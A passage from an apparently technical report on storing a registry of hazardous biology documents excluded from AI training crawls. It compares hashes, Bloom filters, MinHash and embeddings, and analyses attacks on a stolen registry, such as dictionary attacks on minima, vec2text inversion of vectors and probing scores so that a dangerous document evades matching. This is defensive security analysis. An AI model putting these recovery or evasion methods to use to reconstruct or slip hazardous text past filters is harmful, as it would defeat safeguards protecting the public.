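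A Bloom filter, a compact table that can show only that a document is "not listed" or "possibly listed", creates the same kind of doubt. The table starts as a long row of zeros. For each entry, several hash functions pick positions in the row, and the developer sets those positions to one. To check a document, the developer computes its positions with the same functions and sees whether they are all ones. A listed document always passes this check. An unlisted one occasionally passes too, because other entries have set the same positions, and the developer can control how often this happens by changing the table's size. Bloom filters are common in data preparation. *LSHBloom* mentions that the makers of the Dolma corpus used one to remove repeated paragraphs.

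The table applies both methods to the running example. The last two columns assume that the old crawl contains all one million documents and that a thief has matched the file against it.

| Format | Size | Harmless documents matched | Documents left for a thief to check | Share that are real entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SHA-256 | 32 MB | 0 | 1 million | 100% |
| 32-bit codes | 4 MB | 3.0 million | 4.0 million | 25% |
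| 24-bit codes | 3 MB | 735 million | 736 million | 0.14% |
| Bloom filter, one error in a million | 3.6 MB | 12,700 | 1.01 million | 99% |
| Bloom filter, one error in a hundred | 1.2 MB | 127 million | 128 million | 0.8% |

The accurate settings hide almost nothing. The 24-bit codes hide a good deal, but the developer loses 5.8 per cent of its crawl. This loss may be less harmful than it sounds, because the errors fall at random across topics such as recipes, sports and medicine, whereas approximate matching makes most of its errors on text that resembles the entries.

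A thief can undo much of the concealment with a classifier. The two-stage filter from O'Brien and colleagues removed 0.94 per cent of documents, so a thief who kept only what it flagged would be left with about 7 million of the 735 million harmless ones. If the filter also flagged nearly all of the real entries, they would make up about one in eight of the documents kept. At the price per document estimated for the developer's own filtering, running the filter would cost less than $9,000.

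Short codes work better for a short list of documents that filters miss. With 20,000 entries, 24-bit codes match about 15 million harmless documents, or 0.12 per cent of the crawl. An ordinary classifier would not help the thief much, because the list consists of documents that such classifiers missed. A capable language model might still pick them out, and labelling 15 million documents with a small one would cost about $500 at the rate Idahl and colleagues achieved. The protection therefore depends on how well the thief's model can imitate an expert, and it will weaken as models improve.

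Ambiguous codes also make the registry harder to run. A match doesn't prove that a listed document has returned, so the developer can't use matches to count how often removed text comes back. Correcting a basic Bloom filter is also difficult, because resetting the positions of one wrongly listed document may delete other entries that share them. The developer has to rebuild the filter from a full list, which it must keep somewhere else.

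These methods are most useful when combined with a key. A stolen list of keyed 24-bit codes is meaningless to a thief who doesn't have the key. Even if the thief gets both, each code matches hundreds of documents instead of one.

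## MinHash fingerprints: catching edited copies, and what the fingerprint reveals

MinHash fingerprints catch edited copies that exact hashes miss. In the running example they take up 512 MB, at 64 numbers of 8 bytes per document, which is 16 times as much as the SHA-256 codes. A thief can also learn more from them, because each fingerprint reveals some of the phrases in its document, even if the document is private.

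### How the minima measure similarity

Each of the 64 numbers is the smallest value that one hash function gives for any of the document's shingles. In the running example, the shingles are three words long.

The chance that two documents' minima agree equals their Jaccard similarity J. For example, "The cat sat on the mat" and the version that ends in "rug" share three of their five different shingles. A hash function puts the five in a random order, so each is equally likely to come first. If a shared shingle comes first, it is the minimum for both sentences, and the minima agree. If "on the mat" or "on the rug" comes first, it is the minimum for only one sentence, and the minima differ. The chance of agreement is therefore 3/5, which is J for these two sentences.

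The share of the 64 minima that agree is therefore an estimate of J, with a standard error of √(J(1−J)/k) for k hash functions. With 64 functions and a J of 0.8, the standard error is 0.05, so the estimate will usually fall between 0.75 and 0.85. Halving the error takes four times as many hash functions.

A document's fingerprint is the same size however long the document is. Andrei Broder, who developed the method for the search engine AltaVista, estimated the size at a few hundred bytes per document for a collection of hundreds of millions of documents (*Identifying and Filtering Near-Duplicate Documents*).

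### From minima to a lookup

Comparing each page's fingerprint with a million others would take too long, so developers group the minima into bands, for example 16 bands of four. They look up each band of a new page in a table and examine only the entries that match all four minima in at least one band.

All four minima in a band agree with probability J⁴. The chance that a given band fails to match is 1−J⁴, and the chance that all 16 fail is (1−J⁴)¹⁶. For b bands of r minima, the chance of finding the pair is

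P = 1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ

The table gives the result for bands of four and for a stricter arrangement with bands of eight, which needs 128 minima.

| Jaccard similarity | Found with 16 bands of 4 | Found with 16 bands of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 99.99% | 99.99% |
| 0.8 | 99.98% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 12% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.16% | almost never |

*SomaliWeb v1* (Dahir, 2026) used the first arrangement to clean a collection of Somali web text on a laptop. Removing exact duplicates and short or foreign-language texts left 1.08 million documents. MinHash then identified another 10.6 per cent as near-copies in five minutes. The paper gives a 98.4 per cent chance of a match at J = 0.8, but its formula gives the figure in the table.

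The right setting depends on how people change the text. *From Zero to Hero* (Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of Armenian news, where outlets reprint each other's articles with cuts and additions. The usual threshold of 0.8 misses most of these reprints, so the team chose 14 bands of eight hashes, which puts the steep part of the curve near J = 0.72. MinHash then removed 17 per cent of the articles left after exact matching. A registry of scientific papers could probably use a higher threshold than one of news reports.

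Bands of four produce many false candidates. Suppose two unrelated 800-word pages share three stock phrases, such as "at the same time". Their similarity is about 0.002, and the chance that they agree on a whole band is about one in five billion. But the running example has 12.7 quadrillion pairs of page and entry, so if the average pair shared three phrases, the developer would get about 2.5 million false candidates. The developer can reject nearly all of them by comparing the full fingerprints, since a false candidate will agree on only four or five of the 64 minima.

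A registry that holds only fingerprints can't check matches as thoroughly as a developer that has the original text. The pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* uses MinHash only to find candidates, then usually counts the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one document into the other, which requires the text of both documents.

The remaining false matches are pages that do resemble an entry, such as a version of a paper from which the publisher has cut the dangerous steps, or a harmless page built from the same template.

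### A passage inside a longer page

MinHash fails when somebody copies a listed document whole into a much longer page. Suppose an 8,000-word page includes an entire 800-word protocol. The page contains all 798 of the protocol's shingles, but it has 7,998 in total, so J is 798/7,998, or about 0.1. For about nine in ten hash functions, the page's minimum comes from the other text. With 16 bands of four, the developer has about a 1 in 600 chance of finding the page.

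Excerpts have the same problem. If a user pastes a quarter of a listed document into a chat, J is about 0.25 and the chance of a match is 6 per cent.

Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, defined a second measure for this case. The containment of document A in document B is the share of A's shingles that also appear in B:

c(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|

For the copied protocol, containment is 1 however long the page is. Developers already use containment to keep test questions out of training data. Beam's developers, for example, removed any training document that contained at least 30 per cent of a test item's 13-token runs. Runs of that length seldom match by accident, whereas a long book will contain many of the three-word phrases in almost any text.

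Longer shingles are more sensitive to edits. If somebody changes every twentieth word of an 800-word document, about 85 per cent of its three-word shingles survive, the Jaccard similarity is 0.74 and banding almost always finds the copy. With 13-word shingles, the similarity falls to about 0.2 and banding finds the copy 3 per cent of the time. But about a third of the 13-word shingles survive, so a containment test with a threshold of 30 per cent would just catch the copy.

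The simplest way to measure containment is to store a hash of every run. An 800-word document has roughly 1,000 runs of 13 tokens, so the running example would need about 8 GB, more than the 5 GB of the text itself. The list is also easy to turn back into text. A thief who guesses any 12 consecutive tokens, perhaps from a stock sentence, can hash them with each of some 150,000 possible next tokens and see which hash is in the list. The thief then moves along by one token and repeats this. Rebuilding the whole document takes about 150 million hashes, which can be computed in a few seconds.

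Sampling avoids most of this. The developer can keep only the shingles whose hash is divisible by 12, for instance, which leaves about 66 per document and roughly 530 MB in total. The same shingles are kept wherever the passage appears, so all 66 turn up in the 8,000-word page. A 200-word excerpt contains about 16 of them. An average page needs about 50 lookups instead of 16, and the thief can no longer proceed word by word, because most of the shingles in between are missing from the list.

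Alternatively, the developer can divide each document into 100-word passages and fingerprint each one. With 64 minima per passage, the list grows to 4.1 GB. The developer must also fingerprint overlapping passages of every crawled page, because a copied passage rarely starts at one of the page's divisions. If a new passage starts every 25 words, the average page needs about 24 fingerprints. This method finds embedded copies well, but each fingerprint covers only 98 shingles and reveals nearly half of them, which comes close to storing the text.

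### Matching each crawl against a standing index

Most software for finding near-copies works on a fixed collection and starts again when new data arrives. A registry needs a persistent index that it can check each new crawl against. Yang, Aldape and Millidge (2026) describe an open-source system of this kind in *PUFFER*. Their company, Zyphra, has run it on more than 30 billion documents.

PUFFER hashes all the minima in each band into a single 64-bit key. It discards the minima and keeps a sorted list of keys on disk for each band. To check a new document, it computes the document's 16 keys and searches for each one in the corresponding list. It removes the document if any key matches. PUFFER then adds the keys of the new batch to the index, though a developer with a registry would add keys only for documents it wanted to exclude.

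In a test on 2.5 billion real documents, the whole process took about five hours on eight machines, including writing out the cleaned data. At that rate, the crawl in the running example would take about 25 hours. A registry of a million entries should be quicker to search than PUFFER's index, which grew with each of the 100 batches. By the end of the test, PUFFER was removing about 40 per cent of each new batch.

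PUFFER's main advantage over rival methods is that it doesn't need to hold its index in memory. A conventional MinHash table used about 6.5 KB of memory per document and passed the test's 900 GiB limit after 174 million documents. *FOLD* (2026), which searches a graph of similar documents instead of a table of bands, also keeps its index in memory. PUFFER's advantage matters little for a registry, since even the conventional table would need only 6.5 GB for a million entries.

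The format of the keys matters more. At 128 bytes per document, the file shrinks from 512 MB to 128 MB. But without the minima, the developer can't estimate how similar a matched page is or reject accidental candidates, so the bands have to be strict from the start. Yang and colleagues used bands of eight in their comparisons. At that setting, the three stock phrases that two unrelated pages share would produce almost no false matches, but the registry finds only 6 per cent of copies with a similarity of 0.5.

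PUFFER also labels each batch, so a developer could withdraw a bad set of removals. Withdrawal took two milliseconds for a batch that still had its own file, and about six minutes for one that PUFFER had merged into a list of 4.6 billion keys. For merged batches, PUFFER relies on a second copy of the keys, which doubles the storage. Withdrawing a batch affects only future crawls and doesn't bring back documents the developer has already dropped because of it.

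### What the minima give away

As with exact hashes, a thief can process an old crawl the way the developer did and see which pages match. MinHash makes this easier because the thief doesn't need exactly the same text extractor, and if the original page has disappeared, an edited copy on another site will still match.

MinHash also exposes documents that are in no crawl. Each of the 64 minima is the hash of a shingle from the document. A few shingles supply more than one minimum, so the fingerprint of an 800-word document represents about 61 of its 798 shingles. If the hash functions are public, a thief can hash a large dictionary of phrases and look for matches among the stored minima. Hashing ten billion phrases with all 64 functions takes less than two hours on a processor core that computes 100 million hashes per second.

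The dictionary won't contain every technical phrase, but three-word shingles are short enough to guess by trying every combination of words. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives a trillion combinations, which would take about 180 core-hours and cost around $9 to test. Five-word shingles have 100 million times as many combinations, so the thief would have to rely on phrases that somebody has already written down.

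If the thief guesses all 61 shingles this way, they have about a fifth of the document's words, in three-word fragments and in no particular order. That probably isn't enough to follow a protocol, but it may well reveal the organism, the method and some of the materials. A rare phrase could also lead the thief to a related paper. With passage-level fingerprints, the fragments would cover about 86 per cent of the words and overlap so often that the thief could join many of them together.

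Smaller formats reveal fewer phrases. To reverse one of PUFFER's keys, a thief would have to guess all the shingles that produced a band at once, which is practically impossible without a copy of the document. The developer could instead keep only the last byte of each minimum. About 39 million phrases from a dictionary of ten billion would then match each stored byte, and the file would shrink to 64 MB. The developer could still compare all 64 bytes to reject false candidates.

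| Format | Size | Copy with J = 0.8 found | Copy inside a page ten times as long found | Shingles a thief can recover per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 full minima | 512 MB | 99.98% | 0.16% | about 61 of 798 |
| 64 one-byte minima | 64 MB | 99.98% | 0.16% | almost none |
| 16 band keys, 8 minima each | 128 MB | 95% | almost never | almost none |
| One shingle in 12 | 530 MB | nearly always | nearly always | about 66 of 798 |
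| 64 minima per 100-word passage | 4.1 GB | usually | nearly always | nearly half |

Without a secret key, none of these formats stops a thief from finding the listed pages in an old crawl. One-byte minima and band keys protect only private documents.

### Attacks on two other systems

Nobody seems to have published an attack on a MinHash registry of removed text. The closest evidence is *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!*, in which Turati, Kubicek and colleagues (2023) attacked two systems that relied on similarity-preserving hashes to protect people's data.

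One of them was FLoC, a targeted advertising proposal that Google has since dropped. FLoC used SimHash, an alternative to MinHash. SimHash gives each item in a set a list of random numbers, adds the lists together and keeps only the sign of each total, so similar sets get mostly the same signs. Google has also used it to find near-duplicate web pages. In FLoC, the items were the websites a person had visited in a week, and advertisers saw only a group number based on the first part of the hash.

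The researchers had no public browsing data, so they used lists of films that people had watched. They trained a neural network on 120,000 lists to generate plausible new ones. For each generated list, they used optimisation to find the largest subset whose 15-bit hash matched the target's. On average, 12 per cent of the films in these subsets were also in the target's list, compared with about 1 per cent when they started from random lists. About 28 per cent of the subsets contained more than a tenth of the target's films.

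Much of this success came from knowing which films people tend to watch together. Before the researchers used the hash, about 9 per cent of the films in the generated lists were in the target's list. The hash added only a few percentage points, which is unsurprising because it has only 15 bits, compared with 4,096 in a fingerprint of 64 full minima.

The attack on the other system, the MinHash Hierarchy, is closer to one a registry could face. In this proposal for measuring traffic, each checkpoint in a city stores a MinHash fingerprint of passing vehicles' identification numbers. An attacker who knows the hash functions can hash any vehicle's number and compare the results with the stored minima. If one of the hashes is lower than the checkpoint's minimum for that function, the vehicle can't have passed, because its hash would have become the minimum. If a hash equals the minimum, the vehicle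 almost certainly did pass.

Turati and colleagues tested this with 30,000 taxi trips in Porto, 7,744 checkpoints and 200 hash functions. An average trip passed 26 checkpoints, and the attack narrowed the possibilities to about 806 checkpoints, or 10 per cent of the map. Results varied a lot between trips. For one trip, only two routes remained possible. For another, which passed 28 checkpoints, 2,018 checkpoints remained possible, though the attack marked 16 of them as almost certain.

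Here a document corresponds to a checkpoint, and its shingles to the vehicles. A matching hash identifies a phrase just as well as it identifies a vehicle, but ruling out phrases works much less well. An average Porto checkpoint saw only about 100 trips and stored 200 minima, enough to exclude roughly 86 per cent of the trips that did not pass it. With 64 minima for 798 shingles, a thief could exclude only about 8 per cent of the phrases that a document doesn't contain. The attacker in Porto also had just 30,000 numbers to try, whereas a thief has to come up with the phrases to test.

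The researchers' general argument applies to registries without any such adjustment. If a hash can measure how similar two objects are, it must contain information about them. An attacker can guess the text, measure how close the guess is, change it and measure again. This doesn't work with SHA-256, because a guess that is wrong by one letter looks no better than a random one. Making a similarity hash smaller limits how much it can reveal, but also makes it less accurate.

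### Adding noise

Several researchers have tried to protect such hashes by deliberately making some of the stored values wrong. *Locality Sensitive Hashing with Extended Differential Privacy* (Fernandes, Kawamoto and Murakami, 2020) flips some of the bits at random. *Differentially Private Sketches for Jaccard Similarity Estimation* (Aumüller, Bourgeat and Schmurr, 2020) shortens the minima, then adds noise to them, and reports precise estimates as long as the sets are not too small. *PrivMin* (2017) randomises both the choice of minima and which of them to release. All three aim for differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the output can reveal about the underlying data.

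This kind of noise suits a person who wants to deny having watched a particular film, but it is bad at hiding the identity of a whole document, which is what a registry needs. If the developer replaces each stored minimum with a random number half the time, 16 bands of four will find only 64 per cent of identical copies and 34 per cent of copies with a similarity of 0.8. A thief who has the page from an old crawl will still match about 32 of the 64 minima, while an unrelated page will match almost none. The developer could use looser bands to recover the lost matches, but the thief could use them too.

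The noise cuts the number of recoverable phrases to about 31 per document, but one-byte minima reduce it further without losing any matches. Turati and colleagues also object that *PrivMin* and a similar method give guarantees for a single fingerprint, not for a system that combines many.

### Using a secret key

A key works better than noise because the thief doesn't have the key. Fernandes and colleagues illustrate this with a one-bit hash of the ratings a person might give two films. The bit reveals nothing about the person while the random choice behind the hash stays secret, but once that choice is public, there is a 50 per cent chance that the hash reveals one bit of information about the ratings.

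The developer can compute minima with ordinary public functions and then apply a keyed hash to each band before storing it. Equal bands still give equal codes, so the registry finds the same copies as it would without the key. A thief who steals the registry can't use it to test phrases or search an old crawl for the removed text unless the key leaks too.

Keeping the key in a separate hardware device is harder than it was for exact hashes, because each page now needs 16 keyed codes instead of one. At 10,000 requests per second, ten devices would take about 24 days to compute the codes for the crawl. The developer could buy more devices, or accept the risk of putting the key on the machines that process the crawl. Keying every shingle separately would be infeasible because it would take several hundred requests per page.

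Even without the key, a thief may learn something from patterns in the file. Statistical agencies face this problem when they encode people's names to link records. *Options for encoding names for data linking* (2018), a report for the Australian Bureau of Statistics, explains that a keyed hash stops dictionary attacks but leaves frequencies visible, so the most common code probably stands for the most common name. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017), in *Vulnerabilities in the use of similarity tables in combination with pseudonymisation*, found a worse leak in a method of the UK's Office for National Statistics. The office supplied tables of similarity scores alongside the keyed names, which an attacker could use to work out the names.

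Anyone who has the MinHash fingerprints of two entries can estimate how similar the entries are by counting the codes they share. In a graph matching attack, the attacker builds one network of similarities among the encoded records and another among known records, then looks for the best match between them. *Breaking BAD* (2026) describes this kind of attack as a more fundamental threat than earlier ones and concludes that a MinHash encoding of personal records is not secure enough.

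The attack may be much weaker against a registry. Heng, Armknecht and colleagues (2022) found in *On the effectiveness of graph matching attacks against privacy-preserving record linkage* that the attack needs a high overlap between the encoded records and the known ones, and that its success falls sharply without it. The test in *Embedding based Encoding Scheme for Privacy Preserving Record Linkage* (2025), for example, assumed that the attacker had the same datasets. A thief with a whole crawl would have far less overlap, because the crawl has 12,700 documents for every one in the registry. But if the registry contains everything a known filter removed, the thief can run that filter on the crawl and get nearly the same set. A short registry based on experts' decisions is harder to reproduce.

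Developers can also remove the patterns. *Developing realistic attack models for privacy preserving record linkage*, the German Research Foundation's summary of a project it funded, reports that using different keys for different groups of records greatly reduced the success of attacks. A registry could use a separate key for each batch of removals, but the codes of every crawled page would then have to be computed once per key.

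PUFFER's file format offers a less demanding solution. It stores the keys of each band as a sorted list without repeats, and a lookup works without identifying the document a key came from. If the developer applies a secret key and leaves document numbers out of the file, a thief sees 16 lists of random-looking numbers and can't tell which numbers came from the same document. The developer then learns that a page matched but not which entry, so the developer has to keep the reasons for removal elsewhere and can't easily delete a single entry.

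Hashing whole bands also hides the length of the documents. Ahmadian and Cohen (2024), in *Unmasking Vulnerabilities*, study sketches like MinHash for counting the distinct items in a set, which is possible because a larger set tends to have smaller minima. With 64 minima, the count is typically off by about 12.5 per cent. If the developer keyed the hash functions but stored the raw minima, a thief could estimate the length of each document.

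Ahmadian and Cohen also show that someone who can make enough queries can get around the secrecy of hash functions. Their attack submits random subsets of a collection, records the estimated size of each and works out which items have unusually low hashes. Against a widely used counting method, they needed only four times as many queries as the size of the sketch to build sets whose estimated size was wrong by 40 per cent. They attacked size estimates, not similarity scores, so these figures don't carry over directly. But a user who can see exact scores from a registry could try something similar, deleting one phrase at a time from a document and checking which deletions lower the score. That would show which phrases to change so that a dangerous document no longer matches. Answering only "listed" or "not listed" reveals less to such a user.

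## Embeddings: catching rewritten text, and recovering text from vectors

If somebody rewrites a listed document in their own words, few of its shingles survive, and neither exact hashes nor MinHash will find it. An embedding, also called a vector, can still match the rewritten text because it depends more on meaning than on wording. But in the running example, the vectors take up 20 GB, four times as much as the documents. They also match a lot of harmless biology, and a thief can turn them back into rough versions of the text.

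### From page to match

The developer first splits each document into passages. A vector has the same length however long the text is, so a single vector for a long page blends all its subjects, and one dangerous paragraph hardly changes it. Many models also cut off text beyond their input limit. In the running example, each 800-word document becomes five passages of 160 words.

A neural network then computes a vector of 1,024 numbers for each passage. The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity:

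cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and |a| is the length of a. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In many models, vectors of unrelated texts are roughly at right angles. The developer splits and embeds every crawled page in the same way, then looks for the registry vectors nearest to each passage. An index that links each vector to its neighbours can find the nearest vectors without comparing every pair, though it may miss a few.

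High similarity doesn't prove that a page repeats a listed document, so a slower check has to follow. Usually a language model compares the two texts. If the registry holds only vectors, the model has no listed text to compare, but it can still assess whether the crawled page is dangerous. The registry then serves to shortlist pages for the model, which would cost too much to run on the whole crawl.

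### Reworded test questions in training data

The best recent evidence on this method comes from research on benchmarks. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, meaning texts that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They embedded a random 1 per cent of the pretraining data and all the data for later training stages. Embedding this text, about 260 GB in total, took about two days on eight H100s. For each question, they sampled texts from the most similar 0.1 per cent and used a language model to identify duplicates. They then rechecked the accepted texts with a stronger model.

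Every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76 per cent of those in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. The methods that developers normally use to remove test questions found few of these duplicates. The most effective method, a search for shared 50-character strings, removed 6.5 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the methods together removed less than 11 per cent. MinHash with a threshold of 0.8, combined with a check for long shared phrases, removed 0.09 per cent.

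The comparison somewhat favours embeddings, because the researchers used embeddings to find all the pairs in it, which leaves out any duplicates the embeddings missed. Many of the pairs are also probably not copies. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have written without seeing the question.

Phrase matching will probably miss rewritten hazardous text too, since a full rewrite leaves few phrases to match. Embeddings should also be able to find independent descriptions of a listed method, such as a lecture or forum post whose author never read the listed paper.

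The similarity threshold is less likely to carry over. Between 60 and 85 per cent of the sampled pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were true duplicates, and almost none were at the low end of the sample. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP question. If the crawl in the running example held five rewritten versions of each listed document, the rewrites of any given document would be about a million times rarer than those duplicates. Unless harmless look-alikes were also much rarer, most matches above 0.8 would be false. Different embedding models also give different scores to the same pair of texts, so a developer has to set the threshold again for each model.

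Hazardous text is also harder to judge than test questions. A test question is short and has a definite solution, so a language model can check whether two texts pose the same problem. The danger of a laboratory protocol may depend on one temperature or the name of one strain, and changing that detail hardly changes the vector.

At the speed of this study, embedding the 64 TB crawl would take about 94,500 H100-hours and cost just under $190,000, somewhat more than running the filter again. For about $16,000, the developer could embed only the 8.42 per cent of pages flagged by a word list like that of O'Brien and colleagues. But this would miss rewrites in plain language, and catching those is the main reason to use embeddings.

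### Newspaper reprints and smaller models

An older comparison is useful because people identified its duplicates by hand. In *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022) built a dataset called NEWS-COPY from American newspapers. The papers had reprinted the same agency stories with cuts, and scanning added errors. Annotators read every front-page article from four days between 1930 and 1974 and grouped those that came from the same original. Copies in the test data had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.30, measured on three-word shingles. At that similarity, MinHash with 16 bands of four hashes each would find about 12 per cent of pairs.

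The researchers scored each method by the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well its groups agree with the annotators' groups. A perfect score is 100, and random grouping scores about 0. Hashing scored 73.7 and a neural encoder scored 91.5. The researchers had trained that encoder on about 74,000 labelled pairs of newspaper articles. A similar encoder without that training scored 70, worse than hashing.

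The trained encoder also did well on text it had not seen in training. On a set of 90,671 patents, some of them machine translations, it found 2,326 groups of duplicates, while hashing with strict settings found 339. In a sample of the groups that only the encoder found, 4 per cent were not duplicates. Catching machine-translated text matters for a registry because translating a document into another language and back is an easy way to reword it.

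Later results on NEWS-COPY are closer. *RETSim* (Zhang, Vallis and colleagues, 2023) tuned MinHash to a score of 78.3, while two general-purpose embedding models scored 73.0 and 74.2. The paper's own small model, trained on artificially damaged web text, scored 83.1 when it compared chunks of 512 characters, but only 70.4 with one vector per article, because many of the copies were much shorter than the originals. A developer therefore shouldn't save space by storing one vector per document.

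RETSim processed about 8,000 Wikipedia articles per second on one H100, so it could embed the whole crawl for less than $900 if the crawled pages were about as long as those articles. In a test in 41 languages, it found the original of a randomly altered text 98 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for MinHash with only ten hash functions. But Zhang and colleagues trained it to recognise edited copies, so it would probably miss many full rewrites.

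A developer gains little by using RETSim instead of MinHash to find revised versions of scientific papers. On 100,000 scholarly articles, represented by their titles and abstracts, MinHash had an F1 score of 0.92 and RETSim had 0.945.

### When a match only means the same subject

Embeddings place texts about ordinary biology close to texts about dangerous biology. A vaccine study, a safety guideline or a news report about a listed paper shares the paper's organism, methods and much of its vocabulary, so it may score as similar to the paper as a true rewrite does.

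In both sets of experiments, some of the texts matched were related but not copies. The encoder that Silcock and colleagues trained sometimes grouped different articles about one event, or an article with its later update. When Spiesberger and colleagues searched for copies of difficult logic puzzles, most of the close matches that weren't exact copies were much easier puzzles of the same type.

A loose threshold turns the registry into a crude topic filter. The two-stage filter from O'Brien and colleagues would remove about 119 million pages from the crawl in the running example. A registry that matched most of those pages would do the same job less efficiently and would no longer reflect the experts' decisions about individual documents.

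Removing these neighbours may not make the model much safer either. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on the non-duplicate texts most similar to the MBPP questions, its score rose only slightly, from 46.4 to 48.8 per cent. Training on duplicates of half the questions raised its score on that half to 55.1 per cent when the duplicates were reworded and 63.0 per cent when they were exact. Biology may be different, because a model can combine background knowledge from many harmless papers.

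A developer can reduce false matches when it adds a document to the registry, while it still has the text. It can embed a large sample of ordinary biology text, find the harmless passages nearest to the new entry, and set that entry's match threshold just above their similarity scores. It can also train the encoder on difficult non-matching pairs, such as a dangerous protocol and a harmless paper about the same organism. About two-thirds of the non-matching pairs in the NEWS-COPY training data were difficult.

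The language model that makes the final check will also make mistakes. In a hand-labelled sample, the model used by Spiesberger and colleagues accepted as duplicates up to 5.5 per cent of the pairs that were not. Among pairs in which one problem was part of the other, it missed 16.5 per cent in MBPP and 30.4 per cent in CodeForces.

Suppose the search flags one page in a thousand, or 12.7 million pages, of which a million are dangerous. Reading them all with a small language model would cost about $400 at the rate Idahl and colleagues achieved. With an error rate of 5.5 per cent, the model would still remove about 640,000 harmless pages. That is only 0.005 per cent of the crawl, but nearly all of those pages would be about biology or medicine.

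### Recovering text from a vector

A vector can reveal the text it was made from, even though it looks meaningless to a person and many companies have treated it as safe to store. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) showed this with a new attack called vec2text.

The attack works by repeated guessing. One language model, trained on millions of pairs of texts and vectors, takes the stolen vector and generates a first guess at the text. The attacker embeds the guess with the same embedding model the victim used and subtracts the result from the stolen vector. A second language model takes both vectors, their difference and the guess, and generates a better guess. If the target is "The cat sat on the mat" and the guess ends in "rug", the difference helps the second model find the right word. The attacker repeats the correction up to 50 times and can keep several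 candidates at each step.

In the original study, Vec2text recovered 92 per cent of 32-token texts exactly. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with the published models and got 94 per cent. It also confirmed that the attack is much weaker on longer text, with about 8 per cent exact recovery at 81 tokens, although the guesses still contained most of the right words. The longer test used a different embedding model, so length may not explain the whole drop. On biomedical passages of about 127 tokens, the repeat study reported a token overlap score of 43 out of 100, compared with nearly 60 in the original. These scores count common words like "the" as well as technical terms.

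The attack also works on newer commercial models. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained it on embeddings from OpenAI and Mistral and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it exactly recovered 47.4 per cent of health-related instructions, 24.5 per cent of general instructions and 14.4 per cent of Wikipedia passages, ignoring capitalisation and surrounding spaces. The corresponding figures for Mistral's model were 31.6, 18.5 and 9.9 per cent.

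The instructions on health topics were often formulaic questions, such as "What are the symptoms of...", so the high score there doesn't mean that medical text is unusually easy to recover. Elaasar and Lopes did not test how many of these questions the language model could have guessed without a vector. They also stopped after five corrections and kept only one candidate each time, so an attacker who ran more corrections or kept more candidates might do better. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 300 GPU-hours, which would cost about $300 at a dollar per GPU-hour.

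The passages in the running example are about 1,000 characters long, or roughly 210 tokens, much longer than the text in any of these tests. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It used a ready-made vec2text model to invert Wikipedia extracts of up to 512 characters. The recovered wording overlapped little with the original, but the attack recovered 46 per cent of the place names and 26 per cent of the personal names from 98 biographies. It recovered almost nothing from hospital notes full of doctors' shorthand.

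A thief who inverted the registry today would therefore probably learn the subject of each passage and some of its technical terms, but could not trust the quantities or the order of the steps. An attack trained on longer passages of biology would probably work better. The thief would also benefit if the developer used shorter passages to find small excerpts. Splitting each document into 33 passages of 32 tokens would make them a length at which vec2text recovered over 90 per cent of texts exactly, and would increase the file to about 135 GB.

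### Other uses of a stolen file

A thief can also search the vectors by meaning without inverting them. The thief embeds a question about a particular pathogen and ranks the entries by similarity to find the most relevant ones. Hashes and MinHash fingerprints don't allow this. If a relevant entry comes from a public document, a rough reconstruction of its text may then be enough to find the original with an ordinary search engine.

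The thief can identify every listed page by embedding an old crawl and looking for near-perfect matches. This costs as much as the developer's own search, or about $16,000 if the thief first discards pages that a word list doesn't flag. It is much more expensive than the same attack on exact hashes, but a well-funded group could still afford it.

The developer may not be able to prevent all this by keeping its choice of embedding model secret. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) showed that an outside user of a search system can identify its embedding model from a list of candidates. The user sends unusual queries, such as random strings of letters, and compares the documents returned with those each candidate would return. A registry that returns only "listed" or "not listed" would reveal less per query than a search system.

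Even a thief who can't identify the model that produced the vectors can translate them into a known model's vectors. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a network to do this using a million vectors from each model, without any text that both models had embedded. The method relies on different models arranging texts in similar patterns. In batches of 8,192 texts similar to the training data, the translated vector was closest to the correct one 82 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of models. On patient records, which were quite unlike the training data, the rate was below 61 per cent for most pairs and as low as 1 per cent for one. A thief could reduce that gap by training on ordinary biology papers.

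*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) made translation possible with much less computation. It groups each model's vectors into clusters, then pairs clusters across the two models by comparing how similar each one is to the other clusters in its own model. From these pairs it calculates an approximate rotation from one model's vectors to the other's, which it then refines. The method runs on an ordinary processor and needs only about 60,000 vectors, far fewer than the five million in the running example's registry.

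### Noise, rounding and secret transformations

The simplest defence is to add random noise to each stored vector x:

x′ = x + λε

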